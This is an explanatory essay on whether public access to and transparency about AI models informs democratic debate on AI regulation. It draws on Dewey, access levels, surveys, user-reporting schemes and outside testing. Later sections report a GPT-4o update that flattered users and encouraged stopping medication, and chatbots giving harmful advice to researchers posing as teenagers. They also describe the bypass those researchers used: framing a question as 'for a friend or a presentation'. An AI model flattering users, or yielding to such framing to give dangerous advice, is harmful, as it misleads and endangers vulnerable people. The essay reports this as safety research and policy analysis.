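# Transparency and Public Access to AI Models in the Democratic Debate on AI Regulation

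## The argument that openness informs public debate

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models decide how much the public can learn about their models. A developer may publish test results and describe a model's training data, or keep both private. It may let anyone use the model on a website, let anyone download it, or limit access to a few testers. As governments began to write rules for AI, many researchers, campaigners and companies argued that these decisions matter for democracy, because a society with open models and open research can understand the risks of AI and regulate them well.

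Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, a short and widely signed text published in October 2023, argues that "open models can inform an open debate and improve policy making." Its signatories acknowledged that malicious people can abuse open models and that unprepared firms can deploy them badly, but argued that proprietary technology has the same weaknesses and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They also feared that governments would rush into the wrong kind of regulation and concentrate power in ways that hurt competition.

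The statement gathered 1,821 signatures. Among the first names are the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and the ministers then responsible for digital affairs in France and Taiwan. Others worked for firms with a business interest in open models: Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral AI, Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, and Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. The signatories acknowledged having "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". Someone who wanted developers to publish the weights of every model (the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers) could sign, and so could someone who wanted only better monitoring tools for regulators.

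In February 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 people to work out what "open" should mean for AI. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) reports the results; half of its sixteen authors had signed the Joint Statement. The paper lists more than a dozen reasons for openness, including reproducible research, cheaper public procurement and independence from a single supplier. Only a few concern public oversight, such as audits that hold systems to account and tools that let regulators and independent researchers assess risks. The plentiful evidence that open models speed up innovation therefore does little to show that they inform public debate.

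Supporters of open models soon used the argument that openness gives legislators information they need to call for restraint in regulation. In March 2024 Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, presented it to a US Commerce Department consultation. They and their co-signatories asked the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in deciding whether to regulate the publication of open models at all.

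### Transparency and access

Discussions of openness conflate transparency with public access, which a developer can provide separately. Transparency means that the developer or someone else discloses information about a model, such as test results, training data or incidents. Public access means that anyone can use or examine the model itself. A developer provides transparency without access when it publishes a system card, its own report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks, but keeps the model in-house. A free chatbot gives the public access without transparency if its developer discloses nothing about its training.

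Advocates usually want both transparency and access. In *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, written for the Open Technology Institute at the American think tank New America, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) argue that openness serves democratic accountability. Two of their five attributes of openness, open code and open licences, provide access. Two others, information about data sources and about the threats that developers foresee, provide transparency. The fifth is common technical standards, which let people switch between models. Access can also produce transparency, because outsiders who examine a model may publish what they find, and the argument that openness informs public debate depends mostly on this.

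### Dewey on publics and knowledge

The democratic argument for openness is much older than AI. In *The Public and Its Problems*, Dewey (1927) treated a conversation between two people as private so long as its effects stay with them. Once it affects the welfare of many others, it takes on a public character, whether the speakers are a king and his minister or merchants planning a monopoly. He defined the public as everyone whom such indirect consequences affect so seriously that someone ought to manage those consequences systematically, and officials as the people who do this on the public's behalf. Dewey thought that people could not form such a public, let alone direct its officials, without "full publicity" about every consequence that affects them. On this account, a contract between an AI developer and a bank becomes a public matter as soon as it changes the lives of people who did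 not sign it.

Dewey wrote the book largely in response to Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who doubted that the public could do what democratic theory asks of it. Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but did not conclude that experts should govern. He thought experts should carry out the inquiry, while everyone else needed only the ability to judge how the findings bear on common concerns. He compared the public to the wearer of a shoe, who knows best where it pinches even if the shoemaker is the better judge of the remedy. This argument supports transparency more clearly than public access, since citizens must receive the facts and somebody must be free to gather them, but not every citizen has to gather them. Dewey comes close to arguing for public use in one passage, where he contrasts forces that people merely undergo with machines that they understand because they operate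 them. But he adds that the operator's skill extends little beyond the machine and gives no control over the larger course of events.

### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the case for AI has five steps.

1. Citizens and legislators need to know what AI systems do in order to judge and regulate them.
2. Developers know more about their models than citizens and legislators do, and have interests of their own.
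3. Outsiders with access to the models find things that the developers do not report.
4. These findings reach the public.
5. Policy responds.

Citizens may need less knowledge of models than proponents of this argument suppose, or a different kind of knowledge. A legislature can make a bank answerable for unfair loan refusals without knowing how the bank's software makes those decisions. Although Trivedi and Meysenburg support open models, they stress that risk comes from the whole system around a model: its purpose, its setting, human supervision and the chance to correct mistakes. Someone who has studied a model thoroughly may still not know what it does in a hospital. Some disputes about AI are also about values, and Dewey expected "honest divergence" over policy even among people who know the same facts.

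Developers withhold information to protect their competitive advantage and intellectual property and to limit legal exposure, for instance to claims of copyright infringement, according to *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026). *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition has lately made companies less forthcoming about their data and model designs. It adds that developers' staff have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests, and nobody sees everything. Developers therefore know far more than outsiders about how they built a model, but their advantage is much smaller on what it does once millions of people use it. Secrecy is not always in their interest. A firm may disclose a flaw because customers would otherwise distrust it, and a firm seeking investors may be more tempted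 to exaggerate a model's powers than to hide them.

Outsiders with access to a model may still find nothing new, perhaps because they lack the skill, time or computing power. Participants in the workshops behind *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) said meaningful openness depends on people's capacity as well as technical access. Some wanted full transparency, while others wanted conditions that protect a community's sovereignty or safety. Outsiders can also make mistakes, and their employers or causes may influence their conclusions.

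Findings may stay among specialists. Dewey himself raised the objection that most readers do not care for the results of careful research, which remain in "secluded library alcoves". He replied that presentation is an art and that good writers could bring such material to a wide audience. He was less hopeful about the press of his day, which preferred crimes, accidents and quarrels to connected explanation. Delay does similar harm. Dewey thought inquiry should keep pace with events or be of merely "antiquarian interest", a standard that a study may fail to meet if the developer has already replaced the model. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent evaluators from telling the public anything.

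Even a well-informed legislature may do nothing because its parties deadlock or because lobbyists have more influence than the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which concerns the most capable models of the day, treats transparency as a means to accountability, which often also requires some way to check what developers disclose. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* (*Wisconsin Law Review*, 2026) that the public may learn a great deal from an open model and still not control it, because a few companies own the computers on which large models run. They call this a "facade of democratic control". They also worry about the opposite case, in which copies of a model spread so widely that no authority can enforce a rule on them.

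The argument seems to have worked from beginning to end in the case of credit-scoring software. Audits exposed racial disparities in the software, which made it possible for regulators to enforce existing laws against discrimination. Where no such law exists, legislators would have to pass one before a finding could lead to enforcement.

The conclusion needs all five steps to hold, so modest doubts about each one add up. If each step held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold in about one case out of three. This figure only illustrates how a plausible argument can fail often, because the steps are surely not independent. For example, a scandal that reaches the newspapers is also the kind that moves legislators.

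### Levels of access

How much outsiders can find depends on which parts of a model they can reach. Most arrangements fall under one of five levels.

| Level | Who has it | What it allows | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Anyone with a browser or the app | Putting questions to the model and reading its answers | The model's inner workings and its training |
| API (programming interface) | Anyone who registers, mostly programmers and researchers | Running large sets of test questions automatically | The same, apart from a few technical details |
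| Open weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Running, altering and inspecting the model on one's own machines | How the developer made the model |
| Open data and code | Anyone with suitable computers | Tracing behaviour back to training, and repeating the training if money allows | Records of how other people use the model |
| Special access | Outsiders whom the developer chooses | Whatever the developer grants, such as tests before release | Whatever the developer withholds |

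A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and people reach it through a website, an app or an API. Researchers call this black-box access because outsiders see only the questions and answers. An ordinary user may notice one odd answer, but a researcher with the API can ask the same question a thousand times, change one detail, such as a job applicant's sex, and measure how the answers differ. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that some APIs also return the probability of each answer.

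*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes two remaining obstacles. Safeguards on a public product can hide the underlying model's capabilities, and limits on the number of questions may leave a tester with too few answers for a statistically sound result. Governments do not necessarily have better access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical black-box investigator as an outside regulator or an emergency team that arrives after an incident and needs the model owner's cooperation to get deeper access.

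Anyone can download open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and run them without going through the developer. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, point out that this gives users an independence and a privacy that an API cannot guarantee. Users can also look inside the model, though the networks are so complicated that *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* treats using this internal information as a challenge in itself. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, argue that running and maintaining open models takes data and computing power that only a few organisations can provide, and they want public institutions to supply them. A more basic limit for the debate about regulation is that the most powerful models were hosted ones when *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* appeared in September 2025, so outsiders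 who examined an open-weight model in depth were often examining a weaker model than the one that worried legislators.

Weights do not show where a model's behaviour came from. Nobel and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that strikes a Black woman in a wheelchair as she crosses a street at night. The training data would show whether the car's software had learned from enough night scenes, dark-skinned pedestrians or wheelchair users. The weights would help experts judge whether it gave such pedestrians less priority. Only the operating logs would show whether it had detected her or mistaken her for a shadow. Those logs belong to whoever runs the car, and a developer could publish its weights, data and code without releasing any logs.

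Developers who publish only their models' weights often call the models open source, which critics call "openwashing". In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, issued a definition for AI that covers code, weights and information about the training data. Trivedi and Meysenburg read it as requiring access to the data, while Paris and colleagues report that critics attack it for not requiring the data itself. The second reading matters more for the public, because outsiders who have only a description of a dataset cannot check whether it is accurate.

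Special access goes to government institutes, specialist evaluators and other outsiders whom a developer picks, and its depth varies widely. It may be limited to black-box testing before release, in which evaluators question a model without seeing its internals. Most outside evaluators get black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Special access may also include the right to retrain the model without the usual filters, or a full view of its internal calculations, which researchers call white-box access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) includes an arrangement in which evaluators run any test they like on a model's internals but cannot copy its weights, which makes protecting its property a weaker reason for a developer to refuse close inspection. The terms for intermediate levels of access are unsettled. "Grey-box" access means partial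 sight of a model's internals in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, but in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* it means the logs and instructions held by a business that uses another company's model.

Special access to a model does not always offer more than public access. A student with an open-weight model can examine more of it than many official evaluators can examine of a hosted one, and she can tell anyone what she finds.

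### The strong claim and the weak claim

People who appeal to openness in debates on regulation may be making either of two claims. The strong claim is that informed public debate about AI is impossible without public access to the models. The weak claim is that public access improves the debate. Mozilla's signatories made the weak claim when they wrote that open models "can inform" debate. They went further in calling openness and transparency "essential ingredients" of safety, security and accountability, but the strong claim does not follow from this, because the statement concerns those goals rather than public debate and names transparency alongside openness.

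Taken literally, the strong claim is hard to defend. Citizens can argue in an informed way about nuclear reactors and new medicines they have never operated or analysed because, as in Dewey's division of labour, others investigate and publish. A defender may answer that reactors and medicines have independent inspectors with the power to demand data, whereas outsiders who examine AI models mostly see only the models' answers to their questions. This reply has force, but it shows only that some independent people need deep access and the freedom to speak, not that everyone does.

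An advantage of public access over any panel of approved experts is that nobody chooses the investigators. When a developer picks its own evaluators, citizens have to trust that it hasn't left out inconvenient critics, which it cannot do if anybody can test the model.

A single useful discovery by an outsider would make the weak claim true, so it gives legislators less guidance than the strong one. A legislator deciding whether to restrict open weights, or whether to require companies to give researchers API access, has to know how much a given level of access adds to what disclosure and special access already provide, and what its drawbacks are. Nobel and colleagues make the same point when they call openness an instrumental good, whose value depends on which component a developer opens, how far and to what end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had weighed the drawbacks of openness years before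 the Joint Statement. The popular phrase "democratising AI" obscures them, since it can mean either cheaper use of AI or public control over it. A regulator might learn far more about a model's dangers from a few researchers with access to its training data than from wider use of chatbots.

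## What people learn by using AI models

Most people's firsthand experience of AI comes from hosted chatbots. If this limited access already informs the public well, advocates of deeper access need to explain what it would add.

### The case for gradual release

The best-known defence of learning about AI by using it is *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023 by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, OpenAI meant systems that are generally smarter than humans. It planned to release increasingly powerful systems on the way to AGI because it thought a gradual transition was better than a sudden one. People and institutions could then experience each system's benefits and drawbacks while the stakes were still fairly low, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. OpenAI also argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so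 a society without experience of real systems would probably plan badly.

People can learn from using a model without understanding how it works. A teacher who receives thirty unusually fluent essays learns something about AI and homework that she could not have learned from a system card, and her school can change its rules before the next model arrives. But the argument depends on institutions acting between one release and the next, and legislatures often need years to write a law. OpenAI has since acknowledged part of this problem. *AI progress and recommendations* considers a future in which superintelligence develops and spreads at a speed humanity has never seen, and says that if society could not adapt to that in the "normal way", typical regulation could not do much either. *Built for broad benefit* favours an organisation through which the world could slow frontier development when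 necessary, so that society's resilience can keep up.

The technology site The Decoder remarked in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* that learning from released products also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. This does not refute the argument, but the company that profits from each step also decides its size and timing. OpenAI now calls its delayed release of GPT-2 in 2019 too cautious, though its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, regards that staged release as an early example of the gradual approach.

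Critics object that nobody consented to this experiment. ChatGPT users accept the terms of service, but the teacher did not, and neither did an illustrator whose clients now use an image generator. They are the public in Dewey's sense, because other people's transactions affect them. A defender can reply that societies have rarely voted on a technology before its arrival. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) frames the problem better by treating democratic consent as a continuing process, in which people can object to what a government does and withdraw their support. On this view, the lack of a vote before release matters less than the lack of any effective way to object afterwards. OpenAI called for public consultation on major decisions, but did not say who would organise it or whether the result would bind the company.

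The developer of a hosted model can change or withdraw it within days, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from the computers of people who have downloaded it. The public may therefore learn from using an open-weight model that its release was a mistake and have no way to reverse it.

Releases can also speed up competition. Rivals learn from each one what is possible and what customers will pay for, which gives them a reason to hurry. OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the dangers that might lead it to change its plans, along with help for malicious users and social and economic disruption. Competition is a particular problem for gradual release, which is meant to give people time to adapt, because it can shorten the time between releases. The size of this effect is hard to judge, since nobody can observe what rival developers would have done if OpenAI had not released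 ChatGPT.

### Attention after ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT was close to a test of whether public use of AI models affects politics. OpenAI had already offered earlier models to programmers through its API, but from 30 November 2022 anyone with a browser could use one.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after it. Media attention rose tenfold after the launch, from a level that was already high by historical standards. Coverage centred more on experts and political leaders and linked AI more often with danger. The tenfold figure may be somewhat too high because the researchers found their articles through Google Search, which may favour recent pages, although they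 judged that such biases did not seriously compromise the collection.

Legislators also began to talk about AI much more. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) counts this activity in its yearly AI Index. The table combines figures from *Policy and Governance*, a chapter of the 2024 edition, with later ones from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* and the *AI Index Report 2026*.

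| What Stanford HAI counted | 2022 | 2023 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in legislatures worldwide (2024 edition) | 1,247 | 2,175 | – |
| Mentions of AI in legislatures worldwide (2025 edition) | – | 1,557 | 1,889 in 2024 |
| AI bills proposed at US federal level | 88 | 181 | – |
| Witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI | 18 | 131 | 102 in 2025 |
| New US federal regulations on AI | – | 25 | 59 in 2024 |

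The two editions give different totals for mentions in 2023, so their figures do not form a single trend. One edition shows a 74% rise from 2022 to 2023, and the other shows a 21% rise from 2023 to 2024.

*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion of AI surged in all four after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. But priorities differed by country, with American politicians stressing defence and Singaporean politicians linking AI to innovation and the workforce.

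Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that the narratives about AI barely changed after ChatGPT's launch, as the German research centre CAIS reported in *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Throughout the period, the documents expressed confidence that governments can control AI and called for coordinated rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in 2021, before most EU citizens had used a chatbot.

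The timing strongly suggests that ChatGPT contributed to the surge, but it does not show that people's use of ChatGPT caused it. Legislators may have tried the chatbot, read about it, heard from worried constituents or met lobbyists for companies that were suddenly worth more. All of this happened in the same months, and there was no comparable group of countries unaffected by ChatGPT. Stanford HAI says only that the growth in witnesses is "consistent with" the arrival of generative AI, and Ryazanov and colleagues state that they do not establish causality.

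The counts also measure attention, which is different from knowledge. Industry's share of witnesses at AI hearings rose from 13% in the Congress that began in 2017 to 37% in the one that began in 2025, while the share of academics fell from 26% to 15%. Members of Congress were hearing far more about AI, and a growing part of it came from companies they might regulate. Attention does not necessarily lead to stricter rules either. Hearings remained frequent in 2025, when federal policy turned towards deregulation.

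### Users, non-users and support for regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each national sample had at least 2,000 people, with quotas for age, gender and education so that it would resemble the population. Respondents said on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, and support was strong in all seven countries. People who knew more about AI supported regulation more, even when the researchers allowed for age, education, income, political ideology and country. So did people who saw AI as a high risk.

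The correlation between knowledge of AI and support for regulation fits the idea that informed citizens want rules, but worry about AI may lead people both to read more about it and to want regulation. People also learn about AI from newspapers, courses and work, so the result is weak evidence of what they learn by using a chatbot. The survey also included an experiment in which respondents chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals whose features the researchers varied at random. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The experiment tested how the content of a proposal affects people's choices, but not how knowledge affects them, because the researchers did not vary what respondents knew.

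People who use AI more are sometimes less cautious about it. In the public sample of *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), heavier users of generative AI were more willing to see developers build AI that has experiences of its own, more opposed to a ban, and less inclined to think such systems dangerous. This question is unusual, and opinions on it may not carry over to hiring software or medical devices.

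In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals, regular users of generative AI scored more than one standard deviation higher than non-users on AI literacy and about one standard deviation higher on trust. Users were less concerned about patient confidentiality (about 30%, against 66% of non-users) and legal liability (25% against 50%). The two groups were almost equally concerned about factual errors (73% of users and 77% of non-users), so use had apparently not persuaded these professionals that the systems were accurate. It is impossible to say whether use had reassured them about confidentiality, because people who worried about it may have avoided the systems. The survey also measured attitudes to a tool at work, which are quite different from support for regulation.

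Together these studies suggest that knowledge and use may move opinion in different directions, since people who know more about AI tend to support rules more, while people who use it tend to have fewer fears. The comparison is weak, however, because the studies used different questions and different respondents. Statistical adjustment does not always help. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses 2023 survey answers from 1,099 Americans to examine how trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI development or banning certain kinds of AI. It controls for how often respondents encountered AI systems and news about them. This is sensible for a study of trust, but it sets aside the effect of exposure, the effect that matters for the argument about openness.

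An experiment could separate the effect of using AI from differences between people who choose to use it and those who don't. Researchers would give a random half of the participants a chatbot for several months, ask the rest not to use one, and then test what each group knew and which rules it supported. No good experiment of this kind seems to exist. The nearest, *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), randomly assigned participants one of several AI tools and asked them questions before and after, including whether AI should be regulated. None of the four tools had a statistically significant effect on whether participants agreed that AI can make discussions less polarizing. The largest estimated change was 0.23 on the answer scale, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.48. Random assignment is a strength of the study, but social media tools give people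 a narrow experience of AI. Someone who has relied on a chatbot at work for a year may have learned things that such a study cannot reproduce.

An experiment with chatbots also has to distinguish learning from persuasion, since a person who asks a chatbot about AI policy may pick up its opinions along with its facts. *DeliberationBench* (2026) addresses this with a randomised design. Participants gave their views on a set of policy proposals and then wrote between two and ten messages to an AI model. Six of the twelve topics concerned relations between chatbots and people, and the researchers included a control condition because they thought that talking to a chatbot might in itself teach participants something about AI and so shift their views. They compared the shifts with those in earlier Deliberative Polls on the same proposals.

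Stanford HAI reports that both optimism and nervousness about AI rose worldwide in 2025.

### One harmful answer in 10,000 conversations

Even attentive users see only a small part of what a model does. If a harmful behaviour, such as advising someone to stop taking prescribed medicine, occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a user has about a 2% chance of seeing it in 200 conversations (1 − 0.9999^200). She would need nearly 7,000 conversations to have a 50% chance.

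A thousand such people have had 200,000 conversations in total, so they would expect to see the problem about 20 times. About 980 of them could truthfully say they had never seen it. A legislator who asked a few friends about the chatbot would almost certainly hear that it was harmless. Somebody has to collect the thousand users' experiences to find the evidence.

Collecting reports is harder if most affected people don't file one. If only one in 20 does, the 20 cases produce one report on average, and there is a 37% chance that they produce none. It would then take 20,000 users to yield about 20 reports. Having that many users also makes changes easier to detect. If an update to the model doubled the rate of the behaviour, reports from 20,000 users would rise from about 20 to about 40, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. Reports from 1,000 users would rise from about one to about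 two, which is too small a change to support a conclusion.

These figures assume that every conversation carries the same risk, which is rarely true. If 1% of conversations are about medicines, and the behaviour occurs in one in 100 of those and in no others, the overall rate is still one in 10,000. But a user who never mentions medicines runs no risk, while one who asks about them in 200 conversations has an 87% chance of receiving the harmful advice. A low average can therefore hide a serious danger to a small group whose members may have few chances to compare experiences.

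### Collecting users' reports

Dai and colleagues propose a way to collect people's experiences with AI systems, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People who use a particular system, or are affected by it, report experiences they consider harmful. An administrator combines the reports over time and looks for patterns. If a pattern meets a condition set in advance, the administrator acts, for example by investigating further, telling the press or withdrawing an update. The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, or an outsider, such as a government agency or charity. Dai and colleagues knew of no such mechanism in mainstream use for AI.

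Dai and colleagues take VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination, as a model. Early in the Covid-19 vaccination campaign, some doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. A later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the increased risk was mostly limited to younger men, which no single patient or doctor could have established. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints about banks to the bank concerned, which must answer each one. Outside researchers have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had resulted from the database. They attribute this to the bureau's emphasis on resolving complaints one at a time.

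Social media already serve this purpose to some extent for AI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of its flattery, which included endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Public use had clearly revealed a problem that the developer had missed before release and led it to act. But the case was unusually easy because the flattery affected almost everyone, made amusing posts and had a simple remedy. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" after long exchanges with ChatGPT. These accounts reached national magazines, yet Dai and colleagues found no equally decisive response from OpenAI. They suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter had given a rough count of how many people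 shared a complaint, while Reddit threads and magazine features presented individual stories.

A formal system would count the complaints that do not spread, but the counts need careful interpretation. Suppose a minority group makes up a tenth of a bank's loan applicants but files four tenths of the complaints about the bank's lending software. The software may treat them worse, or they may complain more readily. In an earlier method by Dai and colleagues, the administrator states in advance how far reporting rates could plausibly differ between groups. If the administrator assumes that no group is more than twice as likely as another to report the same treatment, the fourfold excess still points to a problem. That conclusion is reliable only if the assumption is sound, and people can also file false reports to damage a company.

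What user reports can achieve depends on who collects them. A developer knows how many conversations took place, so it can turn 20 reports into a rate, and it can change the model. It can also ignore the findings or keep them private. An outside body can publish the findings and press the developer to act, but it usually has only the reports. Mozilla ran such a project in 2020 and 2021, in which volunteers used a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. These videos came disproportionately from YouTube's recommendations, and people who did not speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it changed its system as a result. FairFare, a similar project that collected data on ride-hailing drivers' pay, led to legislation. Outside projects often depend on grants, and several have closed.

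Reporting partly answers the objection about consent. It lets the teacher and the illustrator complain, if the administrator accepts reports from people who do not use the system. But it does not let them refuse the system, and a complaint procedure that never changes anything would hardly count as consent. Dai and colleagues accept that developers may have no duty to act on what the reports reveal.

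### What use cannot show

User reports work best for harms that are fairly common and that someone notices. They are a poor guide to rare, severe dangers. If one conversation in a billion gave somebody real help in building a weapon, other users would almost certainly never see anything like it, and the person who got the help would have every reason not to report it. Twenty cases of a common failure are useful evidence, but a single catastrophe may do its damage before anyone can learn from it.

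Some harms escape notice because they are pleasant or because the victim has nothing to compare them with. People may enjoy a chatbot's flattery, which is one reason to accept reports of harm from their friends and family. An applicant unfairly rejected by software cannot tell how the system treated others. Gradual effects on jobs or children's learning do not appear in any single conversation.

Safeguards can mislead ordinary users just as they hamper outside testers. When a chatbot declines to explain how to attack a power station, the user can't tell whether the model is unable to answer or the developer has blocked the answer. People who have used only a model with strong safeguards, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, could therefore easily underestimate the risk.

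The public cannot learn about a model by using it until the developer releases it, even if the developer's staff already rely on it for their work. This limits the argument for gradual release, because the public's experience is always of an earlier system. That experience remains a fair guide if the next model differs only slightly, but if the next model has abilities the older one lacked, people who know the older one well may be confident about the new one for reasons that no longer apply.

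## What outside researchers can find at each level of access

Researchers can search deliberately for faults that ordinary users come across by accident. They can pose as the users they worry about and, if the developer publishes enough, examine the model's internal workings. Each level of access lets them answer some questions but only guess at others.

### Posing as teenagers

In July 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for online safety laws to cover chatbots, tested ChatGPT for its report *Fake Friend* (2025). Its researchers opened three accounts in the names of invented 13-year-olds. Bridget was depressed, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with drink and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each persona and recorded conversations of up to two hours with GPT-4o. Bridget and Brad each received a harmful answer within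 two minutes, and Sophie received one after 20 minutes. When ChatGPT refused to answer, the researchers got round the refusal by saying the question was for a friend or a presentation.

Others could check this work because anyone can open a ChatGPT account. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, reviewed more than three hours of the conversations for the Associated Press. They found that the chatbot typically warned against the risky behaviour, and often supplied a crisis line, before giving detailed harmful advice. MyNorthwest's *Tech Talk* describes a later test by a Seattle radio station, in which ChatGPT gave detailed explanations about alcohol and drugs mixed with warnings, but refused to draft a suicide letter. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the station had worded its request differently, the company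 had changed something, or the result was due to chance, since a chatbot's answers vary.

The most quoted figure from the test was 53%. To get it, the researchers sent each of their 60 prompts to OpenAI's API 20 times and judged 638 of the 1,200 answers harmful. The API does not carry the birth dates they had entered for Bridget, Sophie and Brad, so the 53% is not the rate at which ChatGPT gave harmful answers to accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The figure is also less precise than 1,200 answers would suggest. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. But answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, and if all 20 were always alike, the real sample would be 60 prompts, with a margin of about 13 points. The test also does not show how often teenagers ask such things, or in what words.

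The group's chief executive went further and called the failures "deliberately designed features" of systems built to flatter. Researchers can show that a harmful answer recurs by querying a model repeatedly, but they would need the company's internal documents to show what the designers intended.

The test came up in the British House of Lords in November 2025. According to the record in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a peer listed how many minutes ChatGPT had taken to give each kind of dangerous advice and asked whether the regulator would act. The minister replied that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if it searches the live internet. Another peer had consulted ChatGPT herself and reported that it responds with empathy to people who write about suicide and guides them to human support. She may well have been right about her own conversation, but it could not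 have shown her how ChatGPT responds to a persistent 13-year-old.

In March 2026 Baroness Kidron moved an amendment to make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or has had no risk assessment. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) includes an explanatory note that credits the centre's reports. In her speech she cited a new report from the centre, which found that eight of ten chatbots would help plan shootings. She also spoke about Megan Garcia, who had come to Parliament two weeks earlier and whose son had killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot. By June the government was using powers in the Crime and Policing Act to bring unregulated chatbots under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, according to a written answer from UK Parliament (2026). The centre's tests gave legislators examples and numbers, though bereaved parents,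 litigants and newspapers were pressing the same point.

### A stronger test, and a dispute about it

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with parental controls and other safeguards for users under 18, in August 2026. Common Sense Media, an American group that advocates for children's safety online, tested it with more than 4,000 prompts and called it an "unacceptable risk", as Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reported in October.

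The group had also tested ChatGPT before the launch, so it could measure the change. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, researchers wrote 390 prompts about mental health, and three child psychiatrists decided that 201 of them called for a crisis response. The older ChatGPT gave a hotline number in 33% of those cases (about 66 prompts) and the teenage version in 23% (about 46). A difference that large would rarely arise by chance. Some of the safeguards did work. The director of the research told NPR that the chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play and that its answers in crises were generally shorter and better, according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

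The alerts to parents caused the sharpest disagreement. Researchers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts and wrote about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI then told them that alerts start only three hours after a parent links the accounts. The researchers answered that only some of their accounts had been within those three hours. They had also asked OpenAI before testing whether the features were fully launched, and OpenAI had confirmed that they were, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. Four alerts did arrive in the wider testing, all from accounts with longer histories. The researchers could not tell a broken alert from one that OpenAI had not yet switched on, because they did not know about the three-hour delay, and a parent would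 not have known about it either.

Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* notes that Common Sense Media's testing institute takes money from the OpenAI Foundation and from companies whose products it evaluates. The institute still reached a harsh verdict here, but the funding may influence which products it chooses to test, and readers cannot check that.

### Terms of service, bans and unannounced changes

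Researchers who test hosted models risk losing their accounts. Developers' terms of service usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and a researcher who tries to obtain a harmful answer looks the same in a developer's logs as someone who wants to use it. Midjourney closed the account of Reid Southen, a film artist who showed that its image generator would reproduce frames from well-known films. Researchers who depend on an account for months of work have good reason to avoid the questions most likely to get it closed, and those are often the ones that matter to the public.

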